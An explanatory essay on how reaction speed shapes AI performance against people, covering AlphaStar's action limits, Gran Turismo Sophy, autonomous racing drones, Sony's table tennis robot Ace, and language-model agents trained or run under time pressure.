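Even useful actions differ in difficulty. The champion Serral once kept up 600 actions a minute for ten seconds, but about a third of them came from holding down a key to produce more units. Selecting one wounded unit in a moving crowd also counts as a single action, but it requires an accurate mouse movement. AlphaStar specifies the unit and the order directly instead of using a mouse, so it can't misclick.

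A fairer comparison would count only actions in combat. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that five-second peaks were usually 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat and 200 to 350 within it. Some combat peaks were higher, but these tended to include orders to the player's base or repeated clicks. Korzekwa could not confirm that any professional had gone above 400 to 450 on combat alone. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar reached about 500 or more in each of its five wins against MaNa, and it had 14 five-second stretches averaging over 400.

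These figures are rough because Korzekwa, who is not an expert at the game, judged by eye whether a player was fighting, and chose a five-second window partly because other people used it. A shorter window would probably have made AlphaStar's bursts look more extreme. Still, the gap in combat is large. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though this is harder to prove than many critics assumed.

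### AlphaStar with tighter limits

DeepMind consulted professional players and set stricter rules for the version of AlphaStar that Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Nature*. This version could take at most 22 different actions in any 5 seconds, less than half the earlier cap. It had to move its view around the map. Within that view it aimed less precisely than a person, because it chose targets on a coarse grid, but outside the view it could aim more precisely.

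The new version also reacted at about human speed. It took 110 ms to act on what it saw, and it decided in advance when to look again, after 370 ms on average. Adding half a wait for a surprising event, as with OpenAI's *Dota 2* program, gives a reaction time of:

110 + 370 / 2 = 295 ms

The true average is longer, because the waits varied and an event is more likely to fall in a long one.

AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European server and reached Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 active players. Playing as the Terran race, it averaged 183 effective actions a minute on the game's counter, while its human opponents averaged 174. At the 99.9th percentile of action rates, AlphaStar reached 487 and the humans 671. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* cautions that human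 peaks include more wasted actions, so AlphaStar may still have had some advantage in combat.

TLO, a co-author of the paper who helped set the limits, wrote that AlphaStar's control was "excellent and precise" but no longer felt superhuman. Korzekwa studied games that players believed they had played against this version and found no peak above 380 actions a minute. In some of those games, AlphaStar also made obvious mistakes, such as trapping its own units inside its base with buildings.

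Vinyals and colleagues also tested how the action limit affected strength. They trained programs with different limits on one map, with Protoss on both sides, and estimated each program's rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of other programs:

| Limit compared with the normal one | Actions allowed per 5 seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
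| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | unlimited | 1,392 |

The ratings use a formula with e where the usual Elo formula has 10, so a given rating gap corresponds to a smaller advantage than in chess. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.73 instead of 0.91.

Halving AlphaStar's normal limit on actions per minute barely weakened it. At a tenth of the limit, or about 26 actions a minute, it was much weaker but still rated 542 points above the game's built-in "elite" opponent, which was rated 603. A high action rate can't explain that lead, because even an ordinary human player takes far more than 26 actions a minute.

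Raising the action limit made the program worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a program allowed more actions spends its training perfecting its control of units and learns fewer strategies. If so, the result reflects how the program trained, and a program that had already learned good strategies might still gain from extra actions. The opponents were other programs, and fast unit control could be worth more against people, who can't match it.

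### Deciding quickly or clicking quickly

One former semi-professional player argued that the dispute rests on a misunderstanding of what makes people good at *StarCraft*. Human hands are fast enough, as MaNa's 615 actions a minute show, but professionals slow down in combat because they have to work out what to do. On this view, AlphaStar takes more useful actions in a fight because it finds the right ones sooner. A professional has the same advantage over a beginner, who needs several seconds to see what the professional sees in an instant, and nobody thinks that is unfair.

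This is a good argument against treating every fast action as a mere reflex. The response delays that Thompson and colleagues measured include the time spent deciding, and they predict rank well. Finding good actions sooner depends on thinking speed. But aiming is harder than the argument implies. A player can switch between two groups without moving the mouse, but has to point at a wounded unit to save it. Some of the drop from about 600 actions a minute to 350 must therefore be due to hand movement, and the recorded games don't show how much.

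Many of the decisions in a fight are also simple. A basic program can follow the rule "pull back any unit that is nearly dead", but a person who knows the rule can't apply it to thirty units at once. Doing so takes great speed but little of the reasoning that people associate with strategy. It is harder to arrive at the fight with a large enough army, which the older programs failed to do against good players. AlphaStar did it even in the disputed games, so its judgement must have been fairly strong. Its action rate and precision then helped it win fights that a human with the same army would probably have lost.

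No one knows how many of the ten games AlphaStar would have won without those advantages, because DeepMind tightened the action limit, restricted the view and retrained the program before the next large test against people. The later results show that a program can outplay nearly everyone without acting faster than people do, but not that it can beat the best players. AlphaStar's highest official rating under the new limits was 6,275, playing Protoss. TLO, whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0 when he was playing an unfamiliar race, was rated about 6,336.

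## Car racing, drone racing and table tennis

An order in *StarCraft II* takes effect almost as soon as a player gives it. Cars, drones and robot arms have mass, so even a perfect decision needs time to change where they are. The time from an event to a finished response has three parts:

response time = sensing + computing + moving

Better cameras and chips reduce the time a machine needs to sense and compute. Even if it decides in a hundredth of a second, how quickly it then moves depends on how hard its motors can push and how well its tyres grip.

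Suppose a car is travelling at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) when an obstacle appears, and its tyres grip well enough to slow it by 10 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = v × d + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the speed, d is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. A driver who reacts in 230 ms needs 11.5 + 125 = 136.5 metres to stop, and a machine that reacts in 25 ms needs about 126 metres. Cutting the reaction time by nearly 90 percent shortens the stopping distance by only 7.5 percent. Those ten metres may decide whether the car hits the obstacle, but they make no difference before a corner, because a driver who knows the track can start braking at the right moment with either reaction time.

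### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Gran Turismo Sport* is a PlayStation racing game with unusually realistic car physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program that Sony's AI laboratory built to race the game's best players. Sophy learned by trial and error. It earned points for progress around the track and for passing other cars, and lost points for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars.

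Sophy takes 23 to 30 ms to receive an observation, choose an action and send it to the game. It observes the game only ten times a second, so an average of 50 ms passes between an unexpected event and the next observation. Its average reaction time is therefore about 75 to 80 ms, compared with the 200 to 250 ms that Wurman and colleagues quote for professional athletes.

In the summer of 2021, three top drivers each tried to beat Sophy's best lap on a different track. Sophy was 1.5 seconds faster than Emily Jones, 0.2 seconds faster than Valerio Gallo and 1.8 seconds faster than Igor Fraga, on laps of 106 to 195 seconds.

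To find out how much of this lead came from quick reactions, the researchers retrained Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms in its perception. All three versions still drove superhuman laps. The test used Lago Maggiore, the track where Sophy's lead over people was smallest, so losing a few tenths of a second would have erased it. The delays may have slowed Sophy somewhat, but reaction speed clearly wasn't what put it ahead of the best human drivers.

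A lap on an empty track contains few surprises. Sophy received exact data on its speed and the load on each tyre, along with a map of the track covering about the next six seconds of driving. With that information, a program can work out the car's present position from an observation 250 ms old. The researchers also tried rates from 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10.

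Sophy gained most of its time in the hardest corners by choosing a better line. It can't brake harder than a person, because the game applies the same physics to both. Fraga often braked later than Sophy and caught up slightly on the way into a corner, but then lost more than he gained because he couldn't take the corner as fast. Jones noticed the same thing in her own driving after watching a replay of Sophy's lap.

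People could copy some of this. Gallo, who had seen Sophy's line around Lago Maggiore, later improved his best time there from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, slightly faster than the 114.249 with which Sophy had beaten him. His reactions presumably hadn't changed, so most of Sophy's original advantage over him had come from knowledge.

Sophy did less well in races against other cars. On 2 July 2021, four copies of Sophy competed against four of Japan's best players in three races, with points for every finishing position and double points in the last race. According to Gran Turismo's own timeline, Sophy had the fastest lap in all three races and won two of them. The human team still won 86 to 70 overall, because the other Sophy cars finished too far back.

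Sophy won the rematch on 21 October 104–52, taking first and second place in every race. Between the two events, the researchers improved the training, enlarged the neural network, slightly changed the rewards and the information Sophy received, and gave it a better mix of opponents to practise against. None of these changes made it react sooner, and it may even have become a little slower, because a larger network takes slightly longer to compute.

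Practice opponents matter because people brake less precisely than Sophy does. When a human driver brakes a fraction of a second early before a difficult corner, a program that has raced only against copies of itself runs into the back of the human's car and receives a penalty. Even a reaction time of 80 ms may not prevent the collision, since the car behind can't brake any harder than the car in front. The program has to leave room in advance, which it will do only if it has learned that people sometimes brake early.

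Sophy's strategy remained weak in October. It overtook at the first chance on a straight, even when this left its opponent enough room to pass it again. It also attacked cars that were about to serve a penalty, when a patient human would have waited for them to slow down. Its speed made up for much of this. In the last race, the leading Sophy car collided with a human driver in the first set of bends, slid off the track, dropped to last place and still won.

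The delay experiment covered only solo laps. A delay of 250 ms would probably do more harm in a race, because other drivers do unexpected things, but the solo lap times can't show how much more.

Driverless cars on real tracks have the same advantage in reaction speed but are still slower than people. *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026) reported in September 2026 that they were a few seconds behind human pace, a huge improvement on early versions, which could barely get around a circuit. But no real car receives the perfect information about its tyres and position that the game gave Sophy.

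### Drones against champions

In drone racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies itself using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course. The drones had the same weight, shape and motors, and the pilots had a week to practise.

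Swift takes 40 ms to respond to what it senses, while expert pilots average 220 ms. At 22 metres per second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 ms and 4.8 metres in 220 ms.

The effect was easiest to see at the start, when both drones waited on a podium for a sound. Swift took off 120 ms before the human pilots on average. This lead was smaller than the 180 ms difference between their response times, perhaps because people react faster to sound than to sight.

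Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's, so the earlier start accounts for at most about a quarter of that lead. Swift also accelerated harder off the podium, took tighter turns, flew a shorter path and kept its motors closer to their limits throughout the race. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it planned further ahead, because its training rewarded progress over a long stretch of the course, whereas pilots seem to plan only as far as the next gate. In the hardest manoeuvre, a dive through two stacked gates, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall.

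Swift also had the advantage of motion sensors that measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the human pilots had the better camera, which took 120 pictures a second to Swift's 30.

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. These 15 wins in 25 races correspond to a lead of only about 70 Elo points. Swift lost four races by colliding with the other drone and four by hitting a gate. It won 15 of the remaining 17, and a human pilot was faster in the other two.

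Those collisions were partly due to poor judgement. Swift didn't know where its opponent was, so it flew every race at the pace it expected to be fastest. A drone that crashes at full speed has usually lost, however quickly it reacts, so a human pilot with a clear lead slows down to reduce the risk. A human pilot who is behind takes more risks.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament between machines and people in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers supplied the drones, chose the course and banned outside tracking systems. Each drone carried a single forward-facing camera. A very small neural network controlled the Delft drone's motors directly, sending 500 commands a second.

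The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a row, but none of the three recorded a finishing time against it. It completed the two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. In the final, neither drone finished. The best human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds, in a race between two people, so the Delft drone was also much faster when it stayed in the air. Two other teams' drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to pilots who took 23 and 24 seconds, though these pilots had no reason to hurry once their opponents had crashed.

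Bahnam and colleagues had trained several versions of their program, and the faster ones crashed more often. Their most reliable version took about 23 seconds and completed 88 percent of its 43 flights. Even a team whose program reacts quickly has to choose before the race how much risk to accept.

In January 2026, a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next contest. He beat a drone built by TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim as waiting for the machine to make a mistake. DroneDJ reports that they had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth and couldn't recover. TII Racing had set the fastest lap by any autonomous drone at the event, 12.032 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama.

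### A robot that plays table tennis

A table tennis player can't learn the course in advance, because the opponent chooses a new shot every time. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second. At that speed, ignoring air resistance, it crosses a 2.74-metre table in 137 ms, before a person with a reaction time of 230 ms could respond. People return such shots by standing further back, where the ball arrives later and slower, or by reading the opponent's swing before the racket touches the ball.

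Sony's table tennis robot Ace can wait to react until it sees the ball in flight. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a delay of 20.2 ms from sensing to action, compared with roughly 230 ms for elite players. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second. Three more sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure its spin up to 700 times a second. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, sensing takes 10.2 ms of the 20.2 ms. A neural network trained in simulation then controls an arm with eight joints.

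After those 20.2 ms, the arm still has to reach the ball. Against a shot that takes 137 ms to arrive, it has about 117 ms left. An arm that starts from rest covers:

distance = ½ × acceleration × time²

At an example acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, the racket can move 34 cm. Sensors that were 1.5 ms faster would add about 1 cm, while motors that were 10 percent stronger would add more than 3 cm. When the delay is already this short, improving the motors can help more than reducing the delay further.

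In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals from the Japanese league. The elite players had competed for more than ten years and trained an average of 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper about Ace.

Journalists have confused matches with games. A match consists of several games, each won by the first player to reach 11 points. Bezmalinović, in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, writes that Ace won one of seven matches against professionals, but it played only two. Aesop Academy (2026) counts one win in seven games against the professionals and seven wins in 13 games against the elite players. The first count fits the scores of the two professional matches, which Ace lost 3–0 and 3–1.

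Quick reactions helped Ace with shots that nobody could foresee, such as balls that bounced off the net. Ace also served well, which didn't require reacting to an opponent. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who together won eight that way.

The professionals beat Ace even though it reacted about eleven times faster than people do, while Sophy stayed ahead of the best drivers even with a reaction delay similar to a human's. Both results depended on what the contest required besides quick reactions. On an empty track, Sophy could plan nearly everything in advance, and it planned better than people did. Ace needed its quick reactions to reach the ball, but to win the point it also had to play a shot that the professional couldn't return.

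The April version of Ace wasn't good enough at that. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said it hit the ball with less force and spin than strong human players. It had learned individual shots much better than tactics within a rally or strategy over a match. It also tended to hit the ball soon after the bounce, even when stepping back would have allowed a better shot, and its engineers thought this limited the shots it could play.

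### How Ace caught up with the professionals

Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. Between February and April 2026 it faced eight more, all with a current or recent world ranking, and won at least one match against seven of them. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results:

| Player | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
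| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | no |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% three weeks later | no |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | no |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | no |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | yes |

The team changed nearly every part of the robot before these matches, but only one change directly shortened its reaction time. Ball detection time fell from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms, which cut the original 20.2 ms reaction time by about 7 percent.

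The engineers made larger changes to the arm. They removed more than 4 kg from the robot's base and fitted stronger motors to the first two joints. The second joint could then accelerate much faster, so Ace could play more aggressive shots with more spin.

The team also made the neural network that controls rallies about twice as large, and trained it on shots from earlier matches, including those of professionals. A single network could now aim left, right or down the middle, with topspin, backspin or a free choice of spin. Ace switched between these nine combinations during a match to make its play harder to predict. The researchers also searched for good serves in simulation with a more efficient method, and practised each serve with many slightly different tosses. More of the serves then worked on the real robot. They mirrored every serve too, so Ace could serve from either side of the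 table.

Playing against stronger people had revealed that the simulation overestimated how much the air slows a very fast ball, so it predicted that a hard smash would drop sooner than it did. The researchers used the new match data to improve the simulation's models of how the ball flies and bounces off the table and the racket.

Ace also had to learn to anticipate. As it trained on harder shots, the ball reached it sooner, and even with a delay of 20 ms the arm often had too little time to get into a good position. The researchers therefore added a reward for moving early towards the place where Ace would hit the ball. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who played against Ace, said it seemed to be waiting already wherever she hit the ball. It moved early, stopped and then hit, as the strongest human players do, and this made its shots hard for her to predict.

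With these changes, Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but still with less spin, which may help explain its weaker results against men. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with more power or better serves could break through its defence. Ono, whose best ranking was only 296th, won every match against it.

The record probably overstates how good Ace is by a little. Three of the seven professionals it beat, Nagao, Shiomi and Okano, lost only in internal matches without outside umpires. All eight professionals were also facing the robot for the first time, while Ace had already trained on shots by other professionals. Hirano said she usually looks for weaknesses in her opponents and tries to unsettle them, and couldn't do either with a machine that showed no emotion. Players might do better once they know how it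 plays, as the professional testers did against DeepMind's *Quake III* programs. Shiomi, the only player who appears twice in the results, did worse the second time, but the team may have improved Ace in between.

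## Language-model agents under time pressure

Ace takes about ten milliseconds to turn what its sensors register into a movement, because a small neural network does it in one short calculation. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions step by step, usually after writing out its reasoning. Such an agent can attempt tasks that nobody trained it for, which Ace and Sophy can't, but the situation keeps changing while it writes. How much the delay hurts its performance depends on the time pressure, which is how fast the situation changes compared with how long the agent takes to decide.

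### Why a fast writer can react late

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first reads its whole input in one pass. It then needs another pass for each token it writes, because every token depends on the ones before it, as Lin, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction*. If the model acts only when it has finished writing, its reaction time is roughly:

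reaction time = time to read the input + tokens written × time per token

A model that runs in a distant data centre also needs time to send its answer over the internet.

Language models generate each token very quickly. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranked 87 models in June 2026, using measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Inception's Mercury 2 came first with 1,075 tokens a second, followed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 358. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 222. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so Gemini 3.5 Flash writes more than 80 times as fast as an advanced typist.

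At 222 tokens a second, however, a model can write only 51 tokens in the 230 ms that a person needs to click a mouse. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before acting, it takes nine seconds. Mercury 2 would need almost two seconds for the same reasoning. To finish it in 230 ms, a model would have to write about 8,700 tokens a second.

Models that write very little can start responding almost as soon as a person. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* measures the wait for the first token of the answer, including any time spent reasoning. In late 2026 the shortest waits were 0.19 seconds for Tiny Aya Global and 0.44 seconds for Phi-4 Multimodal. Both models are small, and a complete action usually takes more than one token.

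Engineers can speed up a model's text generation without changing its output. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which makes generation two to three times faster. Lin and colleagues applied a similar idea to actions. Their program plans three steps ahead and follows the plan as long as events roughly match its predictions. If a prediction is slightly off, a small network adjusts the next action. If it is badly off, the program plans again.

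In a simulation of a walking humanoid, this cut the number of times the program had to plan from 500 to 282 and the average time per step by 25 percent, but the score fell by 7 percent. Without the small network's corrections, longer plans became unreliable. The planner wasn't a language model, but the experiment shows how an agent can save time by predicting, much as the delayed *Melee* programs did.

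### Giving up quality for speed

Faster language models usually have somewhat worse judgement, since larger models tend to make better decisions but take longer to write each token. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Kang and colleagues also varied how many bits the computer uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 can double a model's speed with almost no loss of quality. Going to 4 bits can make it four times as fast, but often ruins its answers. They measured how much the output of each layer of the network changed at 4 bits, then used 4 bits for the layers whose output changed least and 8 for the rest.

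In one test, the models fought each other in the video game *Street Fighter*. Each model read a description of the fight and wrote its next moves. The six best versions were:

| Parameters | Average bits | Reaction time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | 5.99 |
| 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | 2.33 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.19 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −0.44 |
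| 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.25 |

Kang and colleagues call these Elo scores, but they can't be on the usual scale. The best version won 80 percent of its 40 matches against the 16-bit version of the same model. On the usual scale, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, but the reported lead is 6.

The fastest model in the table, with 1.5 billion parameters, came last. It decides in 142 ms, but each action in the game takes about 200 ms, so it has to wait before it can act again. Being faster than the winner therefore helped it little, and it chose worse moves.

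The most nearly equal opponents were two versions of the 3-billion-parameter model. The 8-bit version judged almost as well as the 16-bit version and reacted in 222 ms instead of 349 ms. It won 72.5 percent of 40 matches, equivalent to a lead of about 170 Elo points. Converting 30 percent of its layers to 4 bits raised this to 80 percent, but the difference is only three wins and could be luck. With 60 percent of the layers converted, the model reacted in 178 ms but won only 12.5 percent of its matches, and with 80 percent converted it won none.

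The second test simulated trading, where a bad decision costs money. Each model started with $10,000 and received prices once a second. When the gap between the buying and selling price exceeded 2 percent, the models decided whether to trade. The simulated exchange ranked them by reaction time and gave faster models better prices.

Here the largest model did best. At 16 bits, the 14-billion-parameter model reacted in 1,302 ms and gained 17.2 percent in a day. At 8 bits, it reacted in 801 ms and gained 23.1 percent. With a fifth of its layers at 4 bits, it reacted in 713 ms and gained 26.5 percent. Converting two fifths of the layers to 4 bits cut its reaction time to 623 ms, but its gain fell to 12.9 percent. With three fifths converted, it could not trade.

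The 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed: 3.3 percent with a reaction time of 619 ms, 12.9 percent at 394 ms and 7.3 percent at 386 ms. Acting sooner makes money only if an agent is right often enough, and this model apparently wasn't.

The trading results are weak evidence about real markets. They cover two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon, on a single day, 5 August 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world. On an ordinary day, a gap of 2 percent is very rare in shares that trade so heavily. The price data also have only one entry per second, so they can't show what a trader would have gained by acting 100 ms earlier. The simulation's price rule supplied that gain, so speed was bound to help a model with good judgement. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss is more informative because it happened even though the rule favoured the model.

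### Planning and reacting at the same time

Kang and colleagues changed how fast a model writes. An agent can also save time by writing less. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, compared agents that think briefly with agents that think at length, in three simple games:

- In *Freeway*, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic.
- In *Snake*, it steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear, without hitting anything.
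- In *Overcooked*, it prepares soup together with a partner that follows its own script.

The games advance one step each time the agent has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. If it hasn't, the snake keeps going straight and the cook stands still. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the computer's speed. Wen and colleagues scaled all scores so that 1 was the best result any agent achieved.

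The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without reasoning at length, and chose one action per step. With 8,000 tokens per step, it averaged 0.89 on the easy versions of the games and 0.15 on the hard ones. In one game of *Snake*, it went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later.

The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons for as long as it needs and then writes a plan of several moves. At medium difficulty, its average score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. It recognised the trap in that game of *Snake*, but by then the snake had moved, so the plan no longer fitted its position and the snake hit a wall.

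Wen and colleagues then ran both kinds of model side by side, in a system they call AgileThinker:

1. The planning model starts to reason about the current position and continues for as many steps as it needs.
2. Towards the end of each step, the reactive model reads the newest position and whatever the planning model has written so far, even if it is unfinished.
3. The reactive model chooses an action before the step ends.

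The planning model's exact moves may be out of date, but much of its reasoning is still useful. A warning that the nearest apple leads into a dead end remains true when the snake has moved two squares. At medium difficulty, the average scores over the three games were:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
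| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

On the hard games, with 8,000 tokens per step, the pair scored 0.50 and the reactive agent scored 0.15. When there was plenty of time, the planning agent alone did slightly better than the pair.

The pair's performance depends on how the two models divide the time. Out of 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive model did best with about 2,000 in *Snake* and *Overcooked* and about 5,000 in *Freeway*. With only 500, it had too little time to use the planning model's reasoning.

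Simpler remedies did worse. When the researchers cut off R1's reasoning at the end of each step, it averaged 0.01, because half-finished reasoning rarely led to a usable action. They also had R1 write a program in advance to choose the moves. This worked well in *Freeway*, where a standard search finds the best route, and scored 0.94 with 32,000 tokens per step. In *Snake* it never scored above 0.24. In *Overcooked*, one program left the cook holding an onion because every pot was full, when the cook could have put it down and served the finished soup.

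Running both models didn't always help. On the hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive agent alone averaged 0.42. The pair averaged 0.55 with 8,000 tokens per step but 0.39 with 4,000, presumably because the planning model had written too little to be useful.

These games were also extremely slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens took more than six minutes. Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, with one step every six minutes, and the pair again did best in all three games. In *Freeway*, it scored 0.88, while the reactive agent scored 0.24 and the planning agent 0.12. At the same speed, even the highest time pressure in the study, 4,000 tokens per step, gives an agent about three minutes for each move, whereas people play *Snake* at several moves a second.

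### Training with the clock running

The models in AgileThinker had learned to reason on problems that don't change while the model thinks, so they were never under pressure to answer quickly. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues instead trained a model under time pressure. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on *Snake* and *Frogger*, a road-crossing game much like *Freeway*. Each step allowed 50 to 400 tokens, much less time than in the earlier study. At 222 tokens a second, 50 tokens take 225 ms, about as long as a human reaction.

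The training differed from ordinary training in three ways. First, the game kept running while the model reasoned. A model that thinks too long in *Frogger* gets hit by a car, so it learns that time spent thinking can hurt its play and that how much it hurts depends on the situation.

The second was to show the model each new position as soon as it appears. Normally a model receives the next position only after it has acted, so the cars may have moved by the end of a long chain of reasoning. Schneider and colleagues insert the new position into the text while the model is still reasoning, so it can change its plan partway through.

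The third was to speed the game up gradually. Training begins with 1,600 tokens per step. After every 40 of the 640 rounds of training, the time per step shrinks by the same proportion. To get from 1,600 tokens to 50 in 16 reductions, that proportion has to be:

(50 / 1,600)^(1/16) ≈ 0.81

Each stage is about a fifth shorter than the one before. The model first learns to play well with plenty of time, then with less.

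The researchers added the changes one at a time and tested each version on *Snake* with 50 tokens per step. The score is the share of available points that the model earned. The new task, which was not in the training, was to eat five numbered pieces of food in the right order.

| Training | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a game that waits | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps running | 0.55 | 0.52 |
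| New positions appear during reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Game speeds up gradually | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Letting the game run made the largest difference. Showing new positions helped little at 50 tokens per step, perhaps because that leaves hardly any room to reconsider, but at 200 tokens it raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. Speeding up the game gradually helped most on familiar tasks at 50 and 100 tokens. On the new task, it added only 0.03 at 50 tokens but 0.22 at 200. Each change was added to the earlier ones, so their contributions might have differed in another order.

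Schneider and colleagues counted two kinds of failure in *Frogger*. In a real-time error, the agent loses because it is still thinking when a car arrives. In a logic error, it makes a move that it could have seen was wrong. On a new task with 50 tokens per step, the model with ordinary training lost every game through real-time errors. Another model, trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning, always acted in time, but it lost 76 percent of its games through logic errors and won 24 percent. The model trained with all three changes lost 19 percent through real-time errors and 12 percent through logic errors, and won 69 percent.

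A fixed limit gives every decision the same amount of thought, even though crossing an empty lane needs much less than crossing a busy one. The fully trained model had learned when to stop thinking. With 400 tokens per step, this hardly mattered. The model with the fixed limit won 97 percent of its games, and the fully trained model won 95 percent.

Reasoning was useful even at the fastest pace. The researchers also trained a version that named its action without reasoning. The fully trained model earned an average of 33 percent more on familiar tasks, and the version without reasoning got much worse on tasks it hadn't practised. AgileThinker also did badly, earning an average of 18 percent of the points on new tasks. Its designers had tested it with at least 4,000 tokens per step, though, and 50 to 400 tokens give a planning model little time to produce anything useful.

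Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two flat, simple games with a handful of possible moves, so it is unclear how well the method would work for larger models or outside such games. They counted tokens rather than seconds, which leaves out the time a model needs to read each new position. Gradually speeding up the game, as they did, also requires control over how fast the world changes, which is possible in a simulation but not on a real road.

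### The strongest models of late 2026

The most capable models are slower than some smaller ones. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 highest for intelligence, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, both with their reasoning set to the maximum. In the same tests, smaller models set to reason little finish tasks fastest. GPT-6 Luna takes 0.6 minutes per task and GPT-6.1 Terra takes 1.1 minutes. For these office, coding and science tasks, 0.6 minutes is very fast, but it is more than a hundred times as long as a human reaction.

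A newer model can be both faster and better than an older one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation of completion times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Agents can save time by using fewer tokens to reach a decision. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, of the agents in its coding tests, GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens. Each model still has to trade speed against quality, but a better model can do higher-quality work in the same time.

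Language models can now also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 new scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

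GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor belt. All the models failed at laundry, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they got only five dishes into the rack.

The 61 successes are evidence of planning and control, but little evidence of reaction speed. Chess pieces, plants and dirty dishes stay where they are while a model computes its next action, and success depends on the final result, such as a correct sum on the abacus or enough water in each pot. A slow model could therefore do well on most of these tasks even if the simulation didn't pause for it.

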